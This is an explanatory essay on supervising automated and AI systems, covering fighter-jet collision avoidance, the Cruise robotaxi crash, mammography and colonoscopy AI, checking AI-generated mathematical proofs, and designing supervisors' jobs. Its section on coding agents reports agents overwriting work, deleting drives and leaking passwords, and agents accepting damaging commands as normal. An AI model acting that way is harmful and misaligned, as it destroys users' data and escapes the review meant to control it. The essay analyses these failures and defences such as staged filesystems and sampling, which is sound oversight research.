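The system repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow if it began this manoeuvre and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over. It always uses the same manoeuvre, which makes the manoeuvre easier to verify and more familiar to pilots.

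Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so an overcautious automatic recovery system would keep interrupting them. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots dived towards the ground at different angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, engineers decided that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could work, because an attentive pilot would already have pulled up by then.

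Auto GCAS delays its manoeuvre only as long as the manoeuvre can still succeed, whereas the Uber car in Tempe held back its braking until it was too late. Auto GCAS also does not depend on the pilot noticing anything.

The designers' priorities, in order, were to do no harm, avoid interfering and prevent collisions. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, or when it detects a fault in equipment it relies on. A pilot can interrupt a recovery, reduce the safety buffer for low flying or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that putting collision prevention last was critical to the system's acceptance, which matters because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots turn it off.

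The system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in test flights without a failure. The official count, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, has since claimed at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

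These counts don't give a success rate, which would also require the number of equipped jets that hit the ground anyway. For comparison, *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports 34 F-16 crashes into the ground and 24 deaths between 1992 and 2004, before the system was in service. But the Air Force may have flown more or fewer hours since then.

Auto GCAS worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of an incomplete analysis of its accident data. Shapiro reports that Colonel Pete Mapes reviewed the programme in 2003 and found that the earlier analysis had left out flying hours. Once he added them, he could show that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated.

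Even so, the case for the system is strong, because an unconscious pilot a few seconds from the ground would probably not have survived without it.

### The Cruise collision

A recovery manoeuvre can itself be dangerous if the system is wrong about the situation. Hobbs and colleagues note that, without safeguards, a fault in the navigation equipment could make Auto GCAS roll a jet upside down and pull it into the ground. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi made a similar error when it followed its fallback and dragged a pedestrian.

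Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarizes the investigation by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi could not have predicted that crash, and it slowed only slightly before hitting her. It ran over her with its left wheel before stopping.

Cruise had programmed the car to pull over to the kerb after some collisions and to stay where it was after others. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over. It moved about 20 feet, at 7.7 miles an hour, with the woman underneath. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the software did not detect this because its estimate of the car's position was wrong.

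The woman had dropped out of view of the car's laser sensor, but a side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify them as part of a person or track them, according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). Anyone looking at the image would probably have known not to move the car.

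Pulling over can be a reasonable fallback, because a car stopped in the road can block traffic and cause another crash. Waymo's stalled cars, for example, held up an ambulance and firefighters. Whether it is better to stop or move depends on what is around and under the car, so a fallback is safe only if the system identifies those things correctly.

Cruise's problem was harder than the F-16's. Hills do not move, so engineers can map them in advance. Cruise's software had to interpret a rare event within moments, after the collision had hidden the most important information from one of its sensors.

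Designers can choose the fallback that does less damage if the system is wrong. After hitting something it cannot identify, a car could stay still until a person has checked its camera images. If the stop proved unnecessary, the harm would usually be a blocked lane. In its recall of 950 vehicles, Cruise told the US regulator NHTSA that its cars might pull over when they should stay still, including after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground.

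California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It said, among other things, that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. A permit also limits operation, and the regulator that issues it needs accurate information too.

### When coding agents misuse files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack and 83 pointed out a weakness. Agents had overwritten work, deleted whole drives and leaked passwords.

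Failed user review was a contributing cause in 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt had not given enough information; some reports involved both. Most of these cases therefore involved little or no review. These counts don't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions used it without trouble, and people are more likely to report a wiped drive than a session in which nothing went wrong.

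Existing limits often failed as well. The program that runs the agent's commands contributed to 218 reports, for instance because it filtered commands by their wording instead of their effects. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~", a symbol that also stands for the user's home folder, and deleted that folder. Sandboxes, which restrict the files a program can reach, interfered with legitimate work, so some users turned them off. Sandboxes also didn't protect the files inside them.

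Zhong and colleagues propose putting the limits in the filesystem, which stores and retrieves a computer's files. Their filesystem, YoloFS, applies an agent's changes to a staged copy and leaves the real files unchanged until the user accepts the result. After each command, it takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of what changed, so the agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. The agent needs the user's permission to read sensitive files, and it cannot change these rules or accept its own work.

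The researchers tested this with 11 routine-looking commands that secretly did damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten cases and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes as normal, but they stayed in the staged copy, where a user could still reject them.

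The researchers designed these tasks themselves, and the projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so damage would be harder to spot in a real project. It is also uncertain whether a person would have caught the last three, since the changes had looked reasonable to the agent. The final review is still an approval step, but it is better than usual because it comes only once and shows what happened to the files. On 112 simple routine tasks, YoloFS cut the average number of requests to the user from 0.9 to 0.4, with about the same success rate.

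### When mistakes can be undone

Staging and rollback to an earlier version reduce the need for checking because they make mistakes less damaging. Suppose one command in a thousand is bad, a check takes a minute, and the supervisor catches 60% of the bad commands. If a bad command destroys 40 hours of work, or 2,400 minutes, each check saves an average of 0.001 × 0.6 × 2,400 = 1.44 minutes, which is more than the minute it takes. If she can restore everything in five minutes, each check saves an average of only 0.003 minutes, or about a fifth of a second, and she would do better to let the commands run and fix the occasional mistake.

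At the 13.6% detection rate in Anthropic's experiment, a check saves about 0.33 minutes even when the damage is permanent, which is less time than the check takes. If supervisors are that poor at spotting bad commands, blocking permanent deletion or making deletion reversible makes more sense than adding another prompt. This also supports developers' requests for agents whose actions they can undo.

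Rollback works only if someone notices the mistake while the old version still exists. Among the reports that Zhong and colleagues could classify, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware of it. A late rollback may also discard good work that people have since built on the bad change. Among the reports with enough information to judge recovery, 40% involved some permanent loss.

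Restoring files does not make leaked information secret again. If an agent leaks a password, its owner can change it to limit further damage, but she cannot take back what someone has already read. Other information, such as a patient's medical history, cannot be replaced at all. YoloFS therefore asks for permission before an agent reads sensitive files.

Payments can sometimes be reversed, but often only if the recipient or a bank cooperates. The shop's one-hour wait avoids this problem because a supervisor can cancel a refund before the money is sent. The same arrangement is possible for any output that can wait, although someone still has to look at it before the wait ends.

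Physical actions often cannot be put on hold for human review. A car's swerve cannot be delayed for an hour while someone checks it, and no later command could have undone the injuries in San Francisco. Safeguards therefore have to work before harm occurs, while the machine can still stop or steer away.

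## Checking by sample, by test and by result

The online shop's limits cap its losses at $16,000 between checks, but they don't show how many of the 160 refunds were wrong. A supervisor can estimate that number from a random sample, without reading most of the system's outputs. Her findings help her correct the system, which is the systemic layer of oversight, but they usually come too late to fix the outputs she checked.

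### How many checks are enough

Suppose a share p of all outputs is bad and the supervisor checks n of them, chosen at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − p of turning up nothing, so the chance that all n turn up nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, that figure has to be 5% or less, which means:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

She needs 299 checks if the error rate is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. The total number of outputs hardly matters, so 299 checks are about as informative for a million outputs as for 50,000.

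If a supervisor checks n outputs and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. After 300 checks with no errors, the rate could still be 1%, or 10,000 bad outputs in a million.

Both results assume that she recognises every error she looks at. If she notices only 60% of them, the upper bound rises from 3/n to 5/n. If she notices only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that the testers refused, the bound rises to about 22/n, and an error rate of 7% is compatible with 300 checks that find no errors.

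Sampling also takes time, during which the system keeps working. The two reviewers described at the start, who can carefully check 40 of the 600 outputs produced each hour, need about seven and a half hours for 299 checks. At an error rate of 1%, the system produces about 45 bad outputs in that time. At 0.1%, the reviewers need 75 hours, and the system again produces about 45. The number is the same because the reviewers check one output in 15 at either error rate. Sampling therefore suits errors that an organisation can tolerate dozens of times before it notices, such as wrong refunds, but not errors such as fatal doses.

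Random samples can also miss errors that cluster. Suppose a program that writes drug summaries gets every dose wrong for one rare disease, and that disease accounts for 0.2% of the summaries. A random sample of 299 has only a 45% chance of including at least one of them. A supervisor would find the fault by checking a few summaries for each disease, but she has to think of dividing the outputs that way. The formulas also require separate random draws from the whole period. If she checks 299 outputs in a row on Monday, she learns little about Tuesday, when somebody might install an update.

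### Checking where the risk is

When a team checks outputs at random, most of the ones it checks are fine. It can instead score each output for risk and check those with the highest scores. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs a week and the team can check 500. The team checks the 400 with the highest scores and finds 30 errors. It also checks a random sample of 100 from the remaining 9,600 and finds one error.

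Each of those 100 checks represents 96 outputs, so the one error they found gives a best estimate of 96 missed errors among the outputs that looked safe, three times as many as the team caught. A single error is weak evidence, and the true number could be anywhere from 2 to about 520. But a team that had used all 500 checks on the outputs with the highest scores would have had no estimate, and might have concluded that it was catching nearly every error.

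Checking the outputs with the highest risk scores prevents more harm per check than random checking if the scores are reasonably accurate, while random checks measure what the scores miss. An organisation needs both, particularly if the scores come from the system under supervision, because an error that the system makes with full confidence gets a low risk score. Similarly, a robotaxi that misreads the road with full confidence never requests help.

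### One radiologist or two

A Swedish trial called MASAI tested matching the amount of checking to risk in breast screening. In standard screening there, two radiologists read every mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to an arrangement in which an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. In the AI arrangement, a radiologist still read every mammogram, but a second radiologist read only those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate* explains that the AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

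An early safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with standard reading. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = .052), but the results were enough to show that detection had not collapsed with half as many readers for most women. False positives were 1.5% in both groups.

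The later results come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, for the cancers found; from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) for the interval cancers; and from Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening* for the last two rows:

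| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Using one reader instead of two for every mammogram would have cut it by 50%, so if workload means the number of readings, about one mammogram in eight still had two readers.

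Finding more cancers is not necessarily an improvement, because some would never have made the woman ill. Having another radiologist re-read the low-scoring mammograms would not have settled whether screening had improved, since she might overlook whatever the first one overlooked. The researchers therefore counted interval cancers, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. These cancers are counted whether the AI scored them too low, the radiologist missed them or she trusted the score too much. The count therefore tests the whole screening arrangement without anyone having to decide which part was at fault, but it can't show which part caused any improvement.

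The two rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, a 12% difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show only that the new arrangement was not worse by more than a preset margin, and it did.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is not fully independent evidence, because sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, or 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55). It rises whenever radiologists find more cancers, even harmless ones. They found about seven more cancers for every one fewer interval cancer, and some of the other six or so would presumably have been found at the next screening. The expert panel considers the gain genuine because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

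The number of interval cancers is an imprecise measure of how well screening images were read. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists look again at the screening images of 119 women in Switzerland who later had interval cancers. In 82 cases (69%) they saw no sign of cancer even in hindsight. If Sweden is similar, we can learn little from most of the interval cancers in the trial about how well anyone read the images, and the differences that do depend on reading are hard to detect without a very large number of women. The count also takes two years to complete, by which time the hospital may be using a newer version of the AI.

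### When the supervisor cannot judge the output

Checking a sample doesn't help if the supervisor can't tell a good output from a bad one. The hospital administrator with the drug summary could read ten pages at random and still not know whether they were accurate. She needs a check that doesn't depend on knowing the answer herself.

She could test the program on drugs whose interactions pharmacologists have already settled. This shows how it performs on well-studied drugs, but she is worried about the rare disease because it has not been well studied. If a dose depends on body weight, somebody could recalculate it by a separate method. Recalculation is most worthwhile when checking an answer is far easier than finding it. It takes a while to find two numbers that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 does.

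She could also split the summary into individual claims and compare each with the guideline it cites. This takes patience but little knowledge of pharmacology. It would reveal an invented dose, but not a drug interaction that the program left out.

A second AI system could review the first one's work. If each misses 10% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of errors get past both. If the second system instead misses half of the errors the first one missed, 5% get past both. When the second system objects, the supervisor still has to know which to believe. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about a high-profile proof by a newer OpenAI model. GPT-5.6 Sol called the proof "a serious hallucination". It may have been right, or it may have been too weak to follow the argument.

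Mathematical results can be checked more reliably when they are written as formal proofs, in which every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A fairly simple program can check such a proof, however long it is. Most mathematicians who do this now use a language called Lean. The check doesn't require trust in the AI that produced the proof, much as the F-16's recovery system doesn't require trust in the pilot.

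### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), a newsletter post, reports that all three came from a cluster without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*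 (2026) credits outside experts. If the audit found it, OpenAI could have run the audit before publishing.

For the results without a Lean proof, readers have to rely on the model, on OpenAI's checks and on any experts who have had time to read them. OpenAI warned that some of these results might contain problems. Earlier, in February 2026, it published attempts at ten research problems, and one it was confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

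*New Math from OpenAI* argues that the checking must have been pretty good, because plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few have. This is some evidence, but nobody knows how many of the manuscripts have been read closely. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked through 30 in his field, found seven relevant, and noted that only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Even if experts had carefully read 30 unformalised manuscripts chosen at random and found nothing wrong, the error rate could still be as high as 10% by the 3/n rule. The errors are also likely to cluster, as the three withdrawals did, because some manuscripts build on others.

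The number of unpublished attempts also affects how many of the published results are likely to be false. If the model failed on more than 3,600 problems, and one in a hundred of those failures were wrongly selected as successes, there would be about 36 false results among the 372 families, nearly a tenth. Infobae's later article quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve.

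A Lean file also counts as a check only once somebody runs it. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) lists 38 entries from the release and labels the main result of 19 as formalised, but warns that this label records which files are present, not whether they compile. Outsiders have begun to run the files. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 projects from OpenAI's library to measure how the proofs are built.

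### Whether it is the right theorem

When Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to check that the statement means what the manuscript claims. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a manuscript in OpenAI's collection that requires a two-dimensional object, a requirement its formalisation omits. OpenAI's notes acknowledge the omission, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would not know about it.

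A small error in the formal statement of a theorem can make it trivial. Qiu and colleagues describe an example from a human-run project. The theorem concerned a sequence of random quantities, like a gambler's winnings in each round of a fair game, which are unknown beforehand and average zero. The formal version treated each result as already known before its round. If you know what you will win, and the average given everything you know is zero, you must win exactly zero, so the theorem covered only games in which no money changes hands. Somebody noticed the error and corrected the condition.

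Such mismatches are common enough to matter. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that turned 20 research papers into Lean. Four experts compared the results with the papers and found that 21 of 494 statements were unfaithful, though all 21 had passed Lean's check. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that AI audits found mistakes in 11 of 50 formal statements that people had written and reviewed by hand. The audits also found seven published theorems that were false as printed, mostly because the original papers had left out a trivial assumption.

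Even when the statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the proof in the manuscript. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true claim about a cubic polynomial, with a proof that factorised the polynomial incorrectly, and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot used the correct factors and Lean accepted the result, but this did not confirm the written proof.

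They found the same kind of gap in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One estimate in the paper needs four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and reaches its result by a different route. They do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The theorem therefore looks secure, but referees still need to check the paper, because people will read it and build on it.

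Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, and a mathematician can still compare one theorem with its formal version. That comparison is much less work than checking the proof. Qiu and colleagues report that the main theorem of one large project depends on 227 formal items, and that a tool narrowed the ones whose meaning a person should check to 14.

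AI systems can help with this comparison but are not yet reliable enough to do it alone. Qiu and colleagues tested six models on 197 pairs of informal and formal statements, 110 of which did not match. The best model judged 82.7% of the pairs correctly and misjudged 34. Answering "no match" every time would have been right for 56%.

### Watching the totals

Supervisors can also monitor a system without judging individual outputs, by tracking how often people complain or reverse its decisions. They are mainly looking for drift, a gradual change in accuracy as the system's inputs or surroundings change.

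Suppose an agency's system makes 1,000 decisions a week and staff normally reverse 2% of them. That is an average of 20 reversals a week, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. To limit false alarms, the agency investigates only when the count is more than three standard deviations above 20, which means 34 or more. If the true rate rises to 3%, the count has about a one in four chance of reaching 34 in any week. The agency would take about four weeks on average to notice, and in that time the system would make about 40 more bad decisions than usual. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

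Changes in the inputs can give an earlier warning. A hospital can see that a third of its scans now come from a new machine long before it knows whether the diagnoses were right. But inputs can change without harming accuracy, so someone still has to check the accuracy itself.

The number of complaints depends on how many errors the system makes, how many of the people affected notice, and how many of those complain. If 50 decisions in 1,000 are wrong, 40% of the people affected notice and a quarter of those complain, the agency gets 5 complaints. If errors double to 100 but only 20% of the people affected notice, it still gets 5. Claimants are also more likely to complain when the system wrongly refuses them than when it overpays them, so an agency that adjusts its system to reduce complaints may end up overpaying people rather than making fewer errors.

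Reversals by staff have a similar weakness. If supervisors become complacent and stop looking, reversals fall, and the system appears to have improved.

The correct answer may arrive late, as with interval cancers, or never. When a parole board follows a forecast and refuses to release a prisoner, nobody finds out whether he would have reoffended. The board can compare forecasts with results only for the people it released, so it could be wrong about most of those it refused and its figures would not show it.

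Agreement between a system and its checker is the least trustworthy total, because it stays high when both make the same mistake. LeanReviewBench has some of this risk. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed the reference answers, and a person decided the cases where it was unsure. The model that scored best was also from OpenAI. If both models misread a case in the same way and GPT-6 Astra was confident in its answer, the benchmark counts the mistake as correct.

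A partial remedy is to send a small random sample of cases to people who judge each one without seeing the system's answer. These judges will catch faults that only the machines share, but not those that people also miss, such as a cancer that no radiologist can see on the image. The organisation has to wait for the outcome to discover those. Planting known errors among the outputs is another way to test the supervisors.

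## Jobs, skills and legal duties in the supervising organisation

Every method of supervision described so far needs someone with the time, skill and authority to object, which come mostly from the employer. Even an excellent screen will not help a reviewer much if her manager expects 300 decisions an hour, the pace of the two reviewers with 12 seconds per output.

### Coal mines and joint optimisation

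The idea that employers should design machinery and jobs together comes from British coal mines. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute in London described what happened when mines mechanised. Miners had worked in small groups whose members could do every part of the job and shared the pay for the coal they produced. Productivity suffered under the new "longwall" method, which split the work among three specialised shifts, one to cut the coal, one to move the conveyor and one to load. Each shift earned money for its own task, so the cutters lost nothing if they left an uneven face for the loaders to cope with.

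Later Tavistock studies found mines where multi-skilled teams used similar equipment but shared the pay across all three shifts, and these mines did better. Managers could therefore choose how to organise the work even after they had chosen the machines.

A sociotechnical system consists of the people, machines, jobs, rules and organisation that together produce a result. Joint optimisation means designing all of these for the best combined result. Xu and Gao (2024) write in *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework* that neither the social nor the technical side should be optimised in isolation.

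Suppose a company can choose between two programs that flag suspicious outputs for a supervisor who has 200 minutes a day to check them. The first flags 95% of bad outputs but raises 400 flags a day, so she has half a minute for each. The second flags 90% of bad outputs but raises only 100 flags a day, so she has two minutes for each. If she recognises half of the flagged faults in half a minute and 90% of them in two minutes, she catches 0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5% of bad outputs with the first program and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% with the second. An engineer who compared only the percentage of bad outputs each program flags would choose the first.

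In 1976 Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, turned the idea into nine design principles, which Mumford, in *Socio-Technical Design*, lists. Some are about how to design. The process should match its aims, so a company that wants democratic work should design it democratically. It should specify no more than is essential, and should expect to keep revising the design. Other principles concern the work itself:

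- The group that meets a problem should be able to deal with it, as close to its source as possible.
- Workers need more skills than their daily tasks require, so that they can adapt.
- Boundaries between groups should fall at natural breaks in the work and should not stop people from sharing knowledge.
- Information should go first to the people who need it in order to act.
- Pay and management should reward the behaviour the organisation wants.
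- Jobs should be reasonably demanding, offer something to learn and leave some decisions to the worker.

Hundreds of companies tried such ideas in the 1960s and 1970s, especially in Scandinavia, but Mumford reports that few of the changes lasted. Managers came to see bureaucracy as safer. In Norway, some engineers felt the new arrangements threatened their status, and workers distrusted anything management proposed. Experience in Denmark suggested that redesigning work was extremely difficult when a company was laying people off. Organisations that introduce AI partly to reduce their staff may face the same difficulty if they then want the remaining employees to help design how they will supervise it.

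### What the supervisor's job is like

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had 12 people supervise an AI that graded student tests. All of them had graded such tests themselves. In four workshops, groups of three had 20 minutes to check the AI's marks on 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed the experience and built paper models of a better screen.

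Most participants started by grading every answer again and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon found that they didn't have time for this and that it saved no work. Some felt useless, bored or tired. One participant blamed the layout, which looked like the exams she used to grade and drew her back into old habits. Two groups removed the accept-or-reject choice from individual tests in their designs because it tempted them to judge every test. Removing that choice is the opposite of adding an approval step, and it only makes sense where somebody has decided that checking a subset is enough.

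**Variety** made the job more bearable. Participants preferred ambiguous or unusual answers to routine ones, and one group designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing the strangest. But the cases people enjoy checking may not be the ones the machine gets wrong. One participant found it more satisfying to look for students the AI had unfairly failed than to take points away, since too many points "do not hurt the student". The motive is decent, but a supervisor who looks only for unfair fails will miss errors in the student's favour. An employer can let supervisors choose some cases that interest them, provided they also check a random sample.

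**Feedback** lets a supervisor know whether her interventions helped. For example, participants wanted to see how a correction changed the overall results. Under Cherns's principle about information, both the radiologist who read the scan and the manager who compiles the statistics should learn of a missed cancer. Otherwise the radiologist may repeat the mistake for years without knowing it.

People who are short of time may still check carefully. Some participants felt so responsible for the students' grades that they said they would finish the work in the evening or at the weekend. An employer who allows too little time may therefore get careful checks for a while, because its most conscientious staff give up their free time to do them.

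**Authority to stop** the system has to come with responsibility for it. *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that accountability should always match control, because otherwise people answer for outcomes they could not influence. Formal authority may also have little effect if the employer discourages its use, for example by requiring a supervisor to write a report every time she stops the system but not when she lets it run. Cherns's principle about pay and management applies here too. The software company that set a goal of doubling its merged pull requests was rewarding approval, regardless of its rules on careful review.

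**Separating** supervisors from people who gain from approval is harder. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that nobody supervise an output they benefit from. By that rule, a developer should not be the only supervisor of her own coding agent, since she wants the job finished.

The best evidence for separation comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants went on to pollute less.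 The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much separation would achieve without the rechecks.

There is less evidence for the rest of this job design. Faas and colleagues combined their findings with an established theory of work design to produce twelve considerations. They studied what supervisors wanted and how they felt, but did not measure whether the redesigned screens helped anyone catch more errors. Bored supervisors probably catch fewer errors, and a more interesting job may be worth having anyway, but the size of any gain in detection is unknown.

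### Fixed roles or shared work

The participants in the grading workshops wanted a clear division between the AI's job and theirs. By contrast, Naikar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* that in military operations, emergencies and other fast-changing work, people and machines should be able to work on the same task together or pass it back and forth as circumstances change. They say it is not enough for people to monitor a machine and intervene when it fails.

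They argue that approving a machine's proposals can be impossible. Chess and Go grandmasters have sometimes been unable to tell in time whether a computer's move was brilliant or a blunder. The machine cannot act alone either, because it also makes bad mistakes.

Military transport planning provides a practical example. When a program produced complete schedules for people to accept or reject, the schedules were usually out of date because conditions and the commander's priorities had changed. When planners could adjust the program's assumptions and add their own options, they considered a wider range of solutions than they might have found alone. A planner who works this way also learns what the program assumes, which should make its errors easier to see.

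Field studies of human teams include work on US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews shift from a strict hierarchy to a flatter, informal organisation when conditions require it, without anyone planning the change. People watch each other's work while doing their own and can take over each other's roles.

Such teams depend on long experience and on colleagues who notice when somebody is in trouble. It is uncertain whether an AI system can do this, and the paper's worked example, on ambulance dispatch, is hypothetical. Shared work also makes it harder to say who was responsible for a mistake, and a person who helped to write a plan can no longer check it independently. Clear roles seem better for grading exams, where nothing is urgent and fairness requires an accountable decision. An organisation might share the planning in a flood or on a battlefield and still give one person the authority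 to stop.

### Losing the skill to judge

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people who monitor a machine lose the skills they need to take over from it. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. With the automation off, the pilots' instrument scanning and manual control skills were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

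That is worrying for supervisors, whose job is mostly mental work. But the results also suggested that pilots who stayed actively engaged in supervising the automation kept their mental skills better. The researchers tested the pilots only once, so some may have had better skills all along.

The most widely discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that started using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. The centres were taking part in a trial, so from then on doctors used the AI on some days and not on others.

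The study looked at examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. It compared the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer:

| Examinations | Patients | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
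| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% was statistically significant, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

In a commentary in the same journal, Omer Ahmad described this as the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Trials of AI often compare the same doctors' examinations with and without it. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, pointed out that these trials exaggerate AI's benefit if using it makes doctors worse at working without it.

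Other researchers were more cautious. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the drop in the detection rate. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and said the heavier workload might explain the drop.

The third row of the table strengthens this doubt. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier, although AI usually increases detection. Either their ability had fallen so far that the AI could not make up for it, or the patients or working conditions had changed too.

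Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill, because three months is a short time for that. They might have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight something and searched less actively when it was off. In an earlier laboratory study, Troya and colleagues (2022) found that doctors' eyes moved less across the image when a detection system was on. Such a habit would probably be easier to reverse than lost skill. A better test would follow doctors with and without access to AI over the same months, and then take the AI away.

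People who learn a job with AI have no earlier skill to lose, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that they may never acquire the knowledge they would need to supervise the AI. An organisation could supervise well for years by relying on its older employees and have nobody to replace them.

### Whether supervising wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues make the broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Bainbridge's ironies of automation to argue that extended use of AI weakens the attention, judgement and knowledge of the task that supervising requires.

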